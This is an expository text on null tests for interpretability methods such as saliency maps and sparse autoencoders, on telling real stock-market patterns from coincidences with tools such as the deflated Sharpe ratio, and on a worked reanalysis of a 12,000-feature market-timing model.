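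Later work disputed how much these tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task confounds the comparison. If the only thing in the picture is a bird, a trained and an untrained network might both highlight it for different reasons. On tasks designed to avoid this, Guided BackProp did as well as plain gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how the researcher randomizes the weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient × input so that the outline of the original image disappeared, as it should. That is an improvement, but passing a test is weaker evidence that a method is good in other respects once people design methods to pass it.

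### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a null test by training SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature by whether a language model's description of it was good enough to recognize the feature's activations in other examples.

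In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers ran the trained model with each word replaced by fresh noise every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance. So the random networks probably scored well because each word still had a consistent representation, which an SAE could pick out and a language model could describe.

However, features deeper in the trained network responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. The standard scores didn't capture this difference, because "activates on the word 'bank'" can accurately describe a feature that involves no learned computation.

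There is some evidence that SAEs learn more from trained networks than from random ones, and Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Earlier researchers found that these scores separated trained from random networks with a single layer, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. Another team found much more structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the data the way a particular word is.

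*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting a given concept, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for changing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone.

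These results are less damning than they look, because the SAEs that came closest overall had still learned a good deal. Each feature's direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point, so training could supply up to 36% of its squared length (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When the researchers froze the directions completely, the score for changing facts dropped to about 0.6, so that test still distinguishes learned directions from random ones. The concept test distinguishes them less well. At one setting, an SAE with completely frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will usually match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on SAEs.

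A real finding can also hold up under this kind of control without supporting the feature labels. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect that fine-tuning a language model on example answers had changed it by more than the usual variation between training runs. Detection was just as strong with random directions (z = −16.4) as with the SAE's learned ones (z = −15.9). The change in the model was therefore real, but detecting it didn't require the learned features, so the detection is no evidence that their labels are right. The paper reports results for only one set of random directions.

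### Scores that miss a wrong description

If a random network gets a good score, the measure used to score it may be faulty. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron. They took a correct description, represented as a list of the inputs it applies to, and made it too narrow by deleting about half of those inputs at random, or too broad by adding random inputs until the list had doubled. A reliable measure should score both altered versions lower than the original. The table shows how often some of the measures did so on real neurons.

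| Measure | Score fell when too narrow | Score fell when too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, half the inputs chosen for strong activation | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, ordinary sampling | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |

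Recall is the share of the neuron's active inputs that fit the description. People measure it when they look at a neuron's strongest inputs and ask whether the description fits. It never penalizes a description for being too broad, so "something happened in the market" would get a perfect score for any neuron in a trading network. Precision, the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron, does not penalize a description for being too narrow. Only five of the 18 measures passed: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

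Most of the failures involved neurons that are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 20,000 stock-days (one stock on one day), and a description fits exactly those 10. Broadening the description to fit twice as many stock-days adds 10 false matches, which reduces accuracy only from 100% to 99.95%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active and inactive stock-days, falls even less. Intersection over union, another name for the Jaccard index, falls from 1 to 0.5.

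This may partly explain why the random SAEs did so well. Korznikov and colleagues scored each description by its accuracy on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 that didn't, which amounts to balanced accuracy. That score would hardly change if the description of a rare feature were twice as broad as it should be.

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on neurons whose function they already knew. Correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above wrong ones, averaging 0.88 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.67 for recall. The researchers consider passing their two tests necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable.

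### Choosing a stronger null

Beating random networks is an easy test to pass. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of human brains, uses random-weight models only to test whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the way the text is split into tokens, and the fitted readout. A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, and any of them could produce the result. A trading network that had learned to track volatility would probably beat random networks on a market-stress probe, even if it never used stress to switch from momentum to reversal.

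A stronger null preserves everything except the claimed mechanism. In genetics, for example, researchers try to predict which stretches of DNA switch on which genes. *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (2026) reports that a score based on the internal representations of the model ChromFound reached 0.868, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score based only on the distance between the two pieces of DNA reached 0.877. Matching for distance, so that it could no longer help, lowered the scores to 0.533 and 0.524 respectively. ChromFound's representations had apparently contributed almost nothing beyond distance.

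The choice of null can also reverse a conclusion about a network's internals. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested a direction in Llama-3.2-3B that was supposed to represent a cue. The direction's effect held up against random directions of similar geometry, but new directions derived by the same procedure from shuffled labels reproduced most of it.

However, shuffling is not always the stricter choice. *PhysSAE* (2026) examines networks trained to solve physics equations, where the concepts vary smoothly across space and time. Shuffling a concept destroys this smoothness, so every concept passed easily. *PhysSAE* therefore required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of a comparison group that included untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. Market labels have the same problem because stressed days come in runs. Shifting the whole sequence of labels by a random number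 of months would keep the runs but break their link to particular events.

To test a claim that a trading network switches from momentum to reversal under stress, a firm could train the same architecture on simulated returns. The simulation would copy the real market's volatility and the correlations between stocks, but momentum would work equally well in calm and stressed periods. If the analysis still found a switch, the switch would be a product of the method. This test takes more computation than randomizing weights, because the firm has to train each network on simulated returns.

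Even a strong null can't help the analyst choose between rival explanations that all beat it, such as the 85 circuits that reproduced the tiny XOR network perfectly. Méloux and colleagues consider this the deeper problem. Null tests also catch only false discoveries, so a method that never found anything would pass them all. The analyst therefore also needs to plant something and check that the method finds it.

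Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. In a trading network, an SAE could well miss the features that are active only in a crash.

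## Telling a real market pattern from a coincidence

Suppose a trading network buys stocks whose ticker symbols have K as their second letter. An analyst finds the circuit responsible, confirms it by ablation, measures high coverage on fresh inputs, and finds that no randomized network behaves the same way. The explanation is faithful to the network, but the firm will still lose money on these trades after trading costs, because the letter K has no bearing on future returns. Those stocks happened to do well in the training data, and the network learned the coincidence as readily as it would have learned a real effect.

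A faithful explanation shows that the model uses an association, but not that the association holds in the world. The analyst can't find that out by studying the network further, and has to go back to the market data and consider how a worthless pattern could have got there.

### Where false patterns come from

Coincidental patterns most often come from searching through many signals. Someone who tries enough of them will find one that worked by luck, and training a model on thousands of inputs does much the same thing automatically.

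Survivorship can be just as misleading. Suppose a rule buys the ten stocks that fell the most last year. Two of the companies go bankrupt and their shareholders lose everything, while the other eight stocks gain 20%. The average return is −4%, but a database that lists only companies that still exist will show +20%.

Leakage often comes from using data before it was released. A company's financial year may end on December 31, but investors don't see the accounts until weeks or months later. A backtest (a simulation of a strategy on past data) that uses those accounts on January 1 is trading on information investors didn't have yet. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, guard against this by waiting six months after the end of the financial year before using any accounting figure.

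*Rethinking Beta* (2025) calls confounding the most plausible explanation for why a stock moves with the market index, since economic news and changes in investors' appetite for risk move both. A model that treats the index as the cause will be wrong when something other than these shared causes moves the index, such as a jump in one giant company's shares.

Controlling for the wrong variable can also make unrelated variables look related. Suppose a signal x and a return r are unrelated, and an analyst adds a control c = x + r, perhaps a month-end rating that rises with both. Regressing r on x and c gives r = c − x, a perfect fit with a coefficient of −1 on x. Statisticians call c a collider. Nobody can trade on this result, because c isn't known until after the return.

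Finally, a pattern can be real for years and then stop. This makes luck harder to rule out, because the obvious way to do so is to use more data. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data for 99.9% confidence that it is better than noise. A history that long covers several market regimes, and the pattern may have existed in only one of them. Forty-three years ago, for example, US stocks still traded in fractions of a dollar.

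### Language models that remember the test period

Language models can introduce leakage even when the market data is clean, because their training text may include what later happened to the stocks. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses the example of Kodak, whose shares rose about 318% the day after news of a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. A model that has memorized this will rate the headline as very good news, and the researcher may mistake its recall for an ability to judge news.

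*DatedGPT* (2026) measures the effect by comparing models trained only on text from before the test period with versions also trained on later text. The later text raised the Sharpe ratio of a news-based portfolio from 3.37 to 3.52 for one model, from 3.20 to 3.65 for another, and from 0.86 to 1.46 for a third. A fourth model, which performed poorly throughout, showed no such gain.

The distortion can be much larger. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) tested five language models on the shares of five very large companies. They found prompts that brought out each model's memories of past prices, then reduced the influence of those memories on its answers. For the worst-affected model, the average correction to its returns in the remembered period was −67.1%. For the three larger models, the average Sharpe ratio in 2025, outside that period, changed by no more than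 0.10. We would expect these results if the method removes memory without affecting skill. The effect may be larger than in *DatedGPT* because the training text contains so much about very large companies.

Each of the usual precautions has a drawback. Removing names and dates from the headline leaves subtler clues. Training a separate model for each period is expensive. Testing only on events after the training text ends eliminates the problem but leaves little data. With one year of data, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has an expected t-statistic of only 1.

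### The best of 1,000 worthless strategies

The effect of search is easy to calculate. If a strategy is worthless, its t-statistic is roughly a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 1,000 independent draws averages 3.24. Dividing by the square root of the number of years turns this into an annual Sharpe ratio, so over ten years the best of 1,000 worthless strategies has an expected ratio of:

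3.24 / √10 ≈ 1.0

That is twice the ratio considered respectable for a real strategy, and the t-statistic of 3.24 is far above the conventional threshold of 2. About 23 of the 1,000 strategies will exceed that threshold by luck.

The table gives the expected annual Sharpe ratio of the best worthless strategy for different amounts of search and data.

| Strategies tried | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
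|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 1.22 | 0.86 |

A researcher can easily try 1,000 strategies by combining five signals, ten ways of measuring each, five holding periods and four groups of stocks. Many of those combinations would overlap, so they would count as fewer than 1,000 independent tries.

More data helps, as *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) points out, because it lowers the Sharpe ratio that luck can produce. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the minimum number of years, where N is the number of independent strategies tried and S is the Sharpe ratio that luck should not be able to reach on average:

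minimum years ≈ 2 ln N / S²

For 1,000 strategies and a Sharpe ratio of 1, this gives 13.8 years. The exact figure is about 10.5, so the rule is cautious.

Held-out data helps protect against mistaking a lucky strategy for a good one only if the researcher doesn't also use that data to choose the strategy. If the researcher picks the best of 1,000 worthless strategies and tests only that one on five new years of data, its expected Sharpe ratio in those years is zero. If the researcher instead tests all 1,000 on those five years and reports the best result, the expected ratio is 1.45.

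### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this reasoning into a test. It starts with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. For a single trial, SR₀ is simply zero. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) then measures how far the strategy's own ratio, SR, exceeds that threshold:

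DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) )

T is the number of periods, and both Sharpe ratios are per period, not per year. The denominator adjusts for the skewness γ₃ and kurtosis γ₄ of the returns. This lowers the score of a profitable strategy that makes steady small gains and occasionally suffers a huge loss, because a short record could easily contain no such loss.

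Take a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over ten years of monthly data, or 0.346 a month, and assume its returns are normally distributed. If the trials were independent and worthless, √V is about 0.092. The result then depends on how many strategies the researcher tried:

| Trials | DSR |
|---|---|
| 1 | over 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 |

The usual pass mark is 0.95. The same ten years of returns pass if there were ten trials but fail if there were 100. Nobody can work out the number of trials from the returns, so someone has to record it at the time.

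Colleagues' trials count as well. If ten people each try 100 ideas on the same data and the one with the best result presents it, the correct number of trials is 1,000. The presenter can honestly report 100 and get a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of 0.89 when it should be 0.69. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) notes that it is harder to know which of an analyst's looks at the data count as tests. A researcher who glances at a chart and drops an idea has run a test of sorts, but few would record it.

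Software can record trials more reliably than people do. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes and refines trading strategies. A ledger records every distinct strategy the search evaluates, including each intermediate refinement, and the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) uses the ledger's count instead of an author's estimate. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) shows how much counting every trial can raise the Sharpe ratio a strategy needs. With 545 recorded trials and 139 days of test data, one strategy needed a daily Sharpe ratio above 0.26, or more than 4 annualized, and none of the strategies came close.

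Counting every trial separately can make the test too strict when many trials are nearly identical. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) tried 2,304 configurations and used a clustering method to sort them into nine roughly independent groups. With nine trials, the threshold was 0.11 a month, the strategy's result was 0.09, and the DSR was 0.40. If all 2,304 had counted separately with the same variance, the DSR would have been about 0.02. The strategy failed either way, but in a closer case the choice of clustering method could determine whether a strategy passes.

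The DSR measures how unusual a strategy's result would be if its true Sharpe ratio were only SR₀. The chance that the strategy works also depends on how plausible it was to begin with, so a DSR of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that it works. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this kind of misreading among five common errors.

### What happened to published patterns

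Finance journals have published about 200 stock-market signals, and because each paper's data ended on a known date, researchers can check how the signals performed afterward. *Backtesting and Validation*, a course chapter, cites a 2016 warning by Harvey, Liu and Zhu that a t-statistic of 2 is too lenient when so many signals have been published. They proposed a threshold of 3 for new signals.

In 2016, McLean and Pontiff reported that returns from published stock-market signals were about half as large after publication as in the original samples. Many of the signals might have been flukes, or they might have been real until investors' trading removed the profit. Chen and Zimmermann later rebuilt 212 published signals, and only five earned less than 15 basis points a month in the original periods. This shows that the published results were mostly not errors, but it can't rule out luck, because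 the rebuilt versions use the same historical data.

The timing of the decline is better evidence. A lucky result should vanish as soon as the original sample ends, since nobody had searched the later data. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) finds a slow decline instead. Three years after the samples ended, the trailing three-year average return had fallen by about 25%. The drop was 40% after five years and 50% after ten. The paper attributes 12 percentage points of the 50% drop to selecting lucky results, and the other 38 to a real fall in expected returns.

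Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann tested whether published research did better than a blind search. They built 29,315 ratios from company accounts without using any theory and selected those with a t-statistic above 2 or below -2. After the original samples ended, the published signals kept 53% of their returns and the ratios found by blind search kept 51%.

This is consistent with the search arithmetic because many more ratios passed than chance would produce. About 1,300 of the 29,315 would pass by chance alone, but roughly 6,000 passed in a typical period, so at least three-quarters of those were probably not flukes. The researchers also mined 3,160 portfolios based on the letters in ticker symbols, and the winners earned about zero afterwards. Search is much less likely to mislead in data that contain many real patterns than in data that contain none.

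Newer signals have fared worse. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) examined 72 signals and found that the year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in how much their Sharpe ratios fell. Each later year of publication added 5 percentage points to the loss. Investors may now copy signals faster, or researchers may have searched harder for what was left.

Luck could account for nearly all the differences between the signals in larger stocks since 2006. If all of the roughly 200 signals were worthless, their t-statistics would still have a variance of about 1, and Chen and Welch found a variance of 1.09. A standard correction multiplies each return by 1 − 1/1.09, or about 0.08, which cuts the best signal's return from 66 basis points a month to 6. The correction shrinks every signal by the same proportion, so it would also hide one or two good signals among many worthless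 ones.

A 2019 study by Geoffrey Smith and Russell Robins seems more encouraging. According to the W. P. Carey School's *Decoding the mystery of stock return anomalies*, they tested 15 well-known patterns on data going back as far as 1926. They checked every date at which a pattern might have changed, because picking a date after seeing the data is another form of search. Five patterns were worthless, five were real but too small to trade, and five held up, including momentum. Yet Chen and Welch found that most forms of momentum had stopped working in larger stocks after 2005. Both findings can be right, because a test covering ninety years may lack the power to detect that a pattern stopped working in the last fifteen, especially if it still works in small stocks.

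### Trading a signal that nobody can explain

Renaissance Technologies is the strongest case against requiring an explanation for a pattern, though most researchers feel safer when they have one. By the time Gregory Zuckerman published a book about the firm, its Medallion fund had returned about 66% a year before fees since 1988. A Wealth of Common Sense's *Non-Intuitive Lessons From the Man Who Solved the Market* quotes the book as saying that by 1997, more than half of the signals the firm's researchers were finding were ones they could not fully understand.

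Robert Mercer, who later ran Renaissance Technologies with Peter Brown, said that some signals the firm had traded for fifteen years made no sense. "Otherwise someone else would have found them," he said, in a remark reprinted in RealClearMarkets' *God and Renaissance Technologies' Black Box* (2010). This is a serious argument for trading such signals, because a pattern with an obvious explanation attracts competitors, so an obscure one may last longer.

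People who know Renaissance disagree about how willing it was to trade on patterns it couldn't explain. The same article quotes Robert Frey, who had worked there, as saying that a pattern "can't just be statistically valid". The writer Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed its staff, said that Renaissance would trade without an intuitive explanation but preferred to have one, because an explanation reduced the risk of fitting noise. Mercer also said that a theory about the phases of Venus would need a lot of evidence.

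Suppose a strict test passes one in 1,000 worthless signals and half of the real ones. If one in ten signals of a plausible type is real, about 98% of those that pass will be real. If only one in 10,000 signals of the Venus type is real, only about 5% of those that pass will be. Passing the test is therefore a good reason to believe a plausible signal, but not one of the Venus type. Actual returns showed the same contrast between the accounting ratios and the ticker letters.

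Renaissance's success is also a poor guide to how an imitator would do, because firms that traded on signals they couldn't explain and went bust rarely get books written about them. Even Renaissance's own results are hard to interpret over short periods. One of its funds for outside investors lost 14.39% in October 2025, according to Institutional Investor. *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* (Taub, 2025) reports that the fund gained 12.65% the next month. Either month alone would have given a misleading picture of the firm's methods.

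Brown has said of the firm, "We don't know any economics", but reasoning about causes mattered in its worst moments. In Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023), Brown recalls August 2007, when many quantitative funds lost heavily within days. The firm's model was making larger predictions than he had ever seen, which could have meant that it was broken. Brown concluded instead that other funds were dumping similar holdings and pushing prices to absurd levels, and that prices would have to recover. Three colleagues favoured cutting positions. The firm cut them more slowly than it otherwise would have, and prices rebounded sharply.

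Past returns could not have settled that argument, because the model had no comparable episode to learn from. But Brown's confidence had been misplaced before. In March 2000, the head of risk control worried about the size of the firm's technology holdings. Brown replied that the computer knew what it was doing, and large losses followed. A causal explanation helped in 2007 because it matched what other funds were doing, which Brown could not have known from the model's predictions alone.

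### The case for causal models

López de Prado takes the opposite view to Mercer. In *Causal Factor Investing* (2022), he argues that findings without a causal theory are "likely false", partly because researchers don't record every test they run and partly because they control for the wrong variables. Correcting for the number of tests fixes only the first problem. A researcher who runs a single test can still get the wrong answer by controlling for a collider, a variable that both the supposed cause and the outcome affect.

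López de Prado and Zoonekynd (2025), in *Causality and Factor Investing*, give examples from commercial risk models, which break stock returns down into factors such as growth and earnings yield. In a model for Chile, the estimated effect of growth on earnings yield was 0.082. When they added earnings quality, which they believe is a collider (a variable influenced by both of the others), the estimate changed to −0.028, while the adjusted R² rose from 0.096 to 0.232. An analyst who chose the model with the better fit would have got the sign wrong. They recommend drawing a graph of what causes what and using it to decide which variables to control for.

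This evidence is weaker than it looks. The list of 26 cases includes every result twice, for the long-term and short-term versions of the same model, so there are really 13. Some of the effects are tiny. The cases also show coefficients changing sign, which is different from a strategy losing money. An earlier paper, *Why Has Factor Investing Failed?* (2024), proves mathematically that such errors can cause losses even if the rewards for risk never change. But LeCompte, in *Inherent Misspecification of Factor Models?*, points out that the 2024 paper includes no empirical test.

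A forecasting model that uses only information available before the trade can't include a consequence of the return it is predicting, so it can't have a collider of the kind in the r = c − x example. It can forecast well from associations as long as they stay stable. López de Prado and Zoonekynd accept that such models may forecast well, but object that an investor won't know which risks the profit depends on or what might end it.

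A good explanation for a trading pattern does not seem to protect against mistaking a coincidence for a real pattern. If it did, patterns with good explanations should last longer. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann sorted 199 published signals by the explanation in the original paper. The 36 explained as a reward for risk should have been the most durable, because investors have no reason to trade away fair payment for a risk. These signals lost about 71% of their returns after the original sample periods, compared with 42% for the others. The difference is only marginally significant, but the risk-based signals clearly did decay. Signals backed by mathematical models did no better, although there were only 25.

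Advocates of causal models can fairly reply that these papers didn't test a causal graph. Many authors probably found the pattern before they settled on the explanation, and explanations are easy to come up with after the fact. When a Renaissance employee mistakenly bought five times as many wheat contracts as intended and pushed up the price, the next day analysts and journalists blamed a poor harvest.

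Using a causal method does not guarantee that a pattern is real. *Portfolio Optimisation with Causal Networks* (2026) warns against "causal-washing", where people trust a method more than they should because it is labelled causal. In its tests, the connections in a causal graph grouped assets less well than ordinary correlations did. Adding the directions of cause and effect made up for this, but only because it removed the influence of the overall market, which doesn't require a graph.

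An explanation is most useful when it makes predictions about data that weren't used to find the pattern. Suppose a researcher believes that stocks bounce back after a fall because forced sellers push prices too low. The bounce should then be larger when funds are facing withdrawals and smaller when the fall follows bad results from the company. It should also appear in other countries. If the researcher writes down these predictions before looking at the data, each one is a single test rather than another search for patterns. The pattern should also weaken if forced selling becomes rare, so a firm trading on it can watch for that change. Without an explanation, the firm would have only falling profits to warn it.

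### A checklist for a suspected pattern

The order matters, because the later tests mean little if the data are faulty or nobody knows how many strategies were tried.

1. Write down the claim and count the trials so far, including colleagues' trials. This rules out nothing by itself, but the correction for search depends on it.
2. Rebuild the data as they stood on each date, including companies that later failed. This can rule out survivorship and leakage from revised records.
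3. Delay every input by an extra day or month and rerun the test. If a supposedly slow signal collapses, suspect leaked information. A genuinely fast signal will collapse too, so the result needs interpreting.
4. If a language model produced the signal, test it on events after its training text ends, or use a model trained only on earlier text. This can rule out memory of the outcome, though usually with little data.
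5. Compute the deflated Sharpe ratio from the recorded trials. This can make luck in the search an unlikely explanation, but it can't detect leakage or a confounder.
6. Run the whole search again on something worthless, such as ticker letters. If it produces equally good results, the procedure is at fault.
7. Control for the market, the industry and other known influences, using only information available before the trade. This can rule out the confounders someone thought of.
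8. Test what the explanation predicts in other markets or conditions. This can expose a story that someone invented to fit the data.
9. Subtract trading costs and run the strategy in a second, independently written program. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) notes that a strategy can pass every correction for search and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio in another program.
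10. Trade a small amount, with the conditions for stopping written down in advance. Nobody can have searched data that didn't exist yet, so this is the cleanest test of all. It is also the slowest, and a pattern that passes can still end the following month.

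## A worked case: the market-timing model with 12,000 features

Market timing means holding more of the stock market when its forecast return is high and less when it is low. One published market-timing model has 12,000 features and trains on only 12 months of data at a time, yet it made money in a simulation covering most of a century. Its designers saw that it cut its holdings before recessions and concluded that it had learned to do so. Other economists have since worked out what the model computes and think it learned almost nothing.

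### Turning 15 predictors into 12,000 features

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, forecast the monthly return of the US stock market, using data from 1926 to 2020. They started with 15 predictors: last month's market return and 14 standard ones, such as inflation, the Treasury-bill rate and the ratio of dividends to prices. Nobody knows the true formula that links these to future returns, so the researchers approximated it by adding up a large number of random curves, known as random Fourier features. Each random draw produces two of them:

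sin(2 × ω·x) and cos(2 × ω·x)

Here x is the list of 15 predictor values, ω is a list of 15 random numbers from a normal distribution, and ω·x is the sum of their item-by-item products. Each draw of ω gives two features, so 6,000 draws give 12,000. A linear regression fits one coefficient to each feature, which makes the model a two-layer neural network whose first layer, the random numbers, stays fixed during training.

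Each month, the researchers fitted the coefficients to the previous 12 months, made one forecast, and moved the window forward. Because there were 12,000 coefficients and only 12 returns to match, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. Ridgeless regression picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large coefficients, so it doesn't fit the training data perfectly.

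Forecasts become erratic when a model has about as many features as observations, because only one set of coefficients fits the data and it is usually extreme. With more features, many sets fit, and the smallest of them shrinks as features are added, so the forecasts become steadier. Statisticians call this pattern double descent. Kelly and colleagues proved that, for very large samples, expected performance keeps improving as the number of features grows beyond the number of observations, because more features give a better approximation of the unknown formula. They call this the virtue of complexity and advise analysts to use the largest model they can compute, whereas a traditional statistician would expect this model to fail on new data.

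*The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) reports a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 for the largest models and a t-statistic of 2.9 for their alpha. The out-of-sample R² was well below zero for most of the models, but Kelly and colleagues argue, with some reason, that this matters little to an investor. Suppose the correct forecasts have an R² of 1%, and a model's forecasts are all ten times as large. The model's R² is then −80%, but trading in proportion to its forecasts gives the same Sharpe ratio as trading in proportion to the correct ones.

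### The plot that seemed to explain the performance

Kelly and colleagues plotted the model's positions over time and compared them with the dates of US recessions. They report that the strategy reduced its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period, and say the model learned to do this. An earlier version of the paper, *The Virtue of Complexity in Machine Learning Portfolios* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2021), attributed much of the gain to the models' "remarkable ability to predict recessions".

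The plot is a slice in the sense used so far, and nobody disputes that the positions fell. But 14 out of 15 is a recall figure, so it doesn't count the times when the positions fell and no recession followed. The word "learned" is also hard to reconcile with the training procedure. The regression starts from scratch every month and uses only the last 12 months of returns. Just before a recession, the model usually had no examples in those months of how stocks behave in one. It also kept nothing from earlier windows that did contain a recession.

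Something else must have made the positions fall. To find out what, Nagel rewrote the model's forecast in a form a person can read (*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, 2025).

### From 12,000 coefficients to 12 weights

Put the features for the 12 training months into a table Z, with one row per month, and let z be the current month's features. Substituting the ridgeless coefficients into the forecast and rearranging gives:

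forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

w = z Zᵀ (Z Zᵀ)⁻¹

Here r₁ is the latest month's return and r₁₂ the oldest. The 12,000 coefficients no longer appear, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the last 12 market returns. You would get the same weights by trying to reproduce the current month's 12,000 feature values from those of the 12 earlier months. A month whose features are more like the current ones generally gets a larger weight.

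This doesn't yet show that anything is wrong, since every linear regression produces a weighted sum of past returns. For example, a regression might use decades of data to forecast the market from its previous month's return. After a month in which the market rose, it gives positive weights to returns that followed other rises and negative weights to returns that followed falls. If rises usually led to falls, the forecast would be negative. A regression can therefore learn if it gives large weights to the right episodes, so the next step is to find out which months get large weights in the 12,000-feature model.

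The weights depend only on products of one month's features with another's. For each random draw, the rule cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b) turns the product into a cosine of the difference between the two months. Averaging thousands of these cosines removes the randomness and leaves a formula known as a Gaussian kernel:

similarity = exp(−2 × d²)

Here d is the distance between the two months' lists of 15 predictors. The similarity is 1 for identical months and falls towards zero as d grows. Rahimi and Recht introduced random features in 2007 to approximate kernels on large datasets with less computation. With only 12 months of data, the kernel is easy to compute directly, and random features take more computation to get almost the same answer.

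### Why the weights produce momentum

Most of the 15 predictors change slowly. This month's dividend-price ratio, for example, is usually closer to last month's than to the one from ten months ago. Recent months are therefore the most similar to the current one, so their returns get the largest weights and the forecast follows momentum.

Volatile predictors also shrink the weights, because all the months in the window are further apart and every similarity is lower. An example with a two-month window shows both effects. Suppose that in a calm period the squared distance is 0.4 between neighbouring months and 0.5 between months two apart, and that both squared distances are twice as large in a turbulent period. The last column assumes that the market rose 3% in the latest month and 1% in the month before.

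| Period | Weight on latest return | Weight on the return before | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.3% |
| Turbulent | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.6% |

The forecast is half as large in the turbulent period as in the calm one, although the past returns are the same. The calculation includes no test of whether momentum works or whether it works better in calm periods.

With a training window of several decades, the same method would be sensible, because it would average the returns that followed earlier periods when dividends, interest rates and the other predictors resembled today's. A 12-month window contains no such periods, so the method can only average recent returns.

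The exact derivation does not apply to the original model, because Kelly and colleagues divided each feature by its standard deviation within the window, and no known formula covers this case. Nagel found by experiment that the kernel formula with a simple correction approximated the model well. The resulting weight on the latest return had a correlation of 0.99 with the real model's weight, and the forecasts had a correlation of 0.93.

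### A rule that fits on one line

Nagel then dropped the features and the kernel and wrote down a rule with the same two properties:

forecast = 0.05 × (1/σ²) × Σ (12 − k)/78 × r(k months ago)

The sum runs from k = 0, the latest month, to k = 11, and σ² is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the window. The weights fall linearly from 12/78 to 1/78 and add up to 1, with more than half on the latest four months. The factor of 0.05 only scales the positions to about the size of the original model's.

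Over the full test period, the 12,000-feature model's alpha had a t-statistic of 2.42, compared with 3.68 for the simple rule's alpha. When Nagel controlled for the rule's returns, the model's alpha fell by about two-thirds and its t-statistic dropped to 0.95. The remaining third may not be zero, but it is too small to distinguish from luck. Controlling for the kernel version's returns instead left an alpha of almost exactly zero. The 12,000 features therefore add nothing to the 15 predictors, and the predictors seem to add little beyond their volatility.

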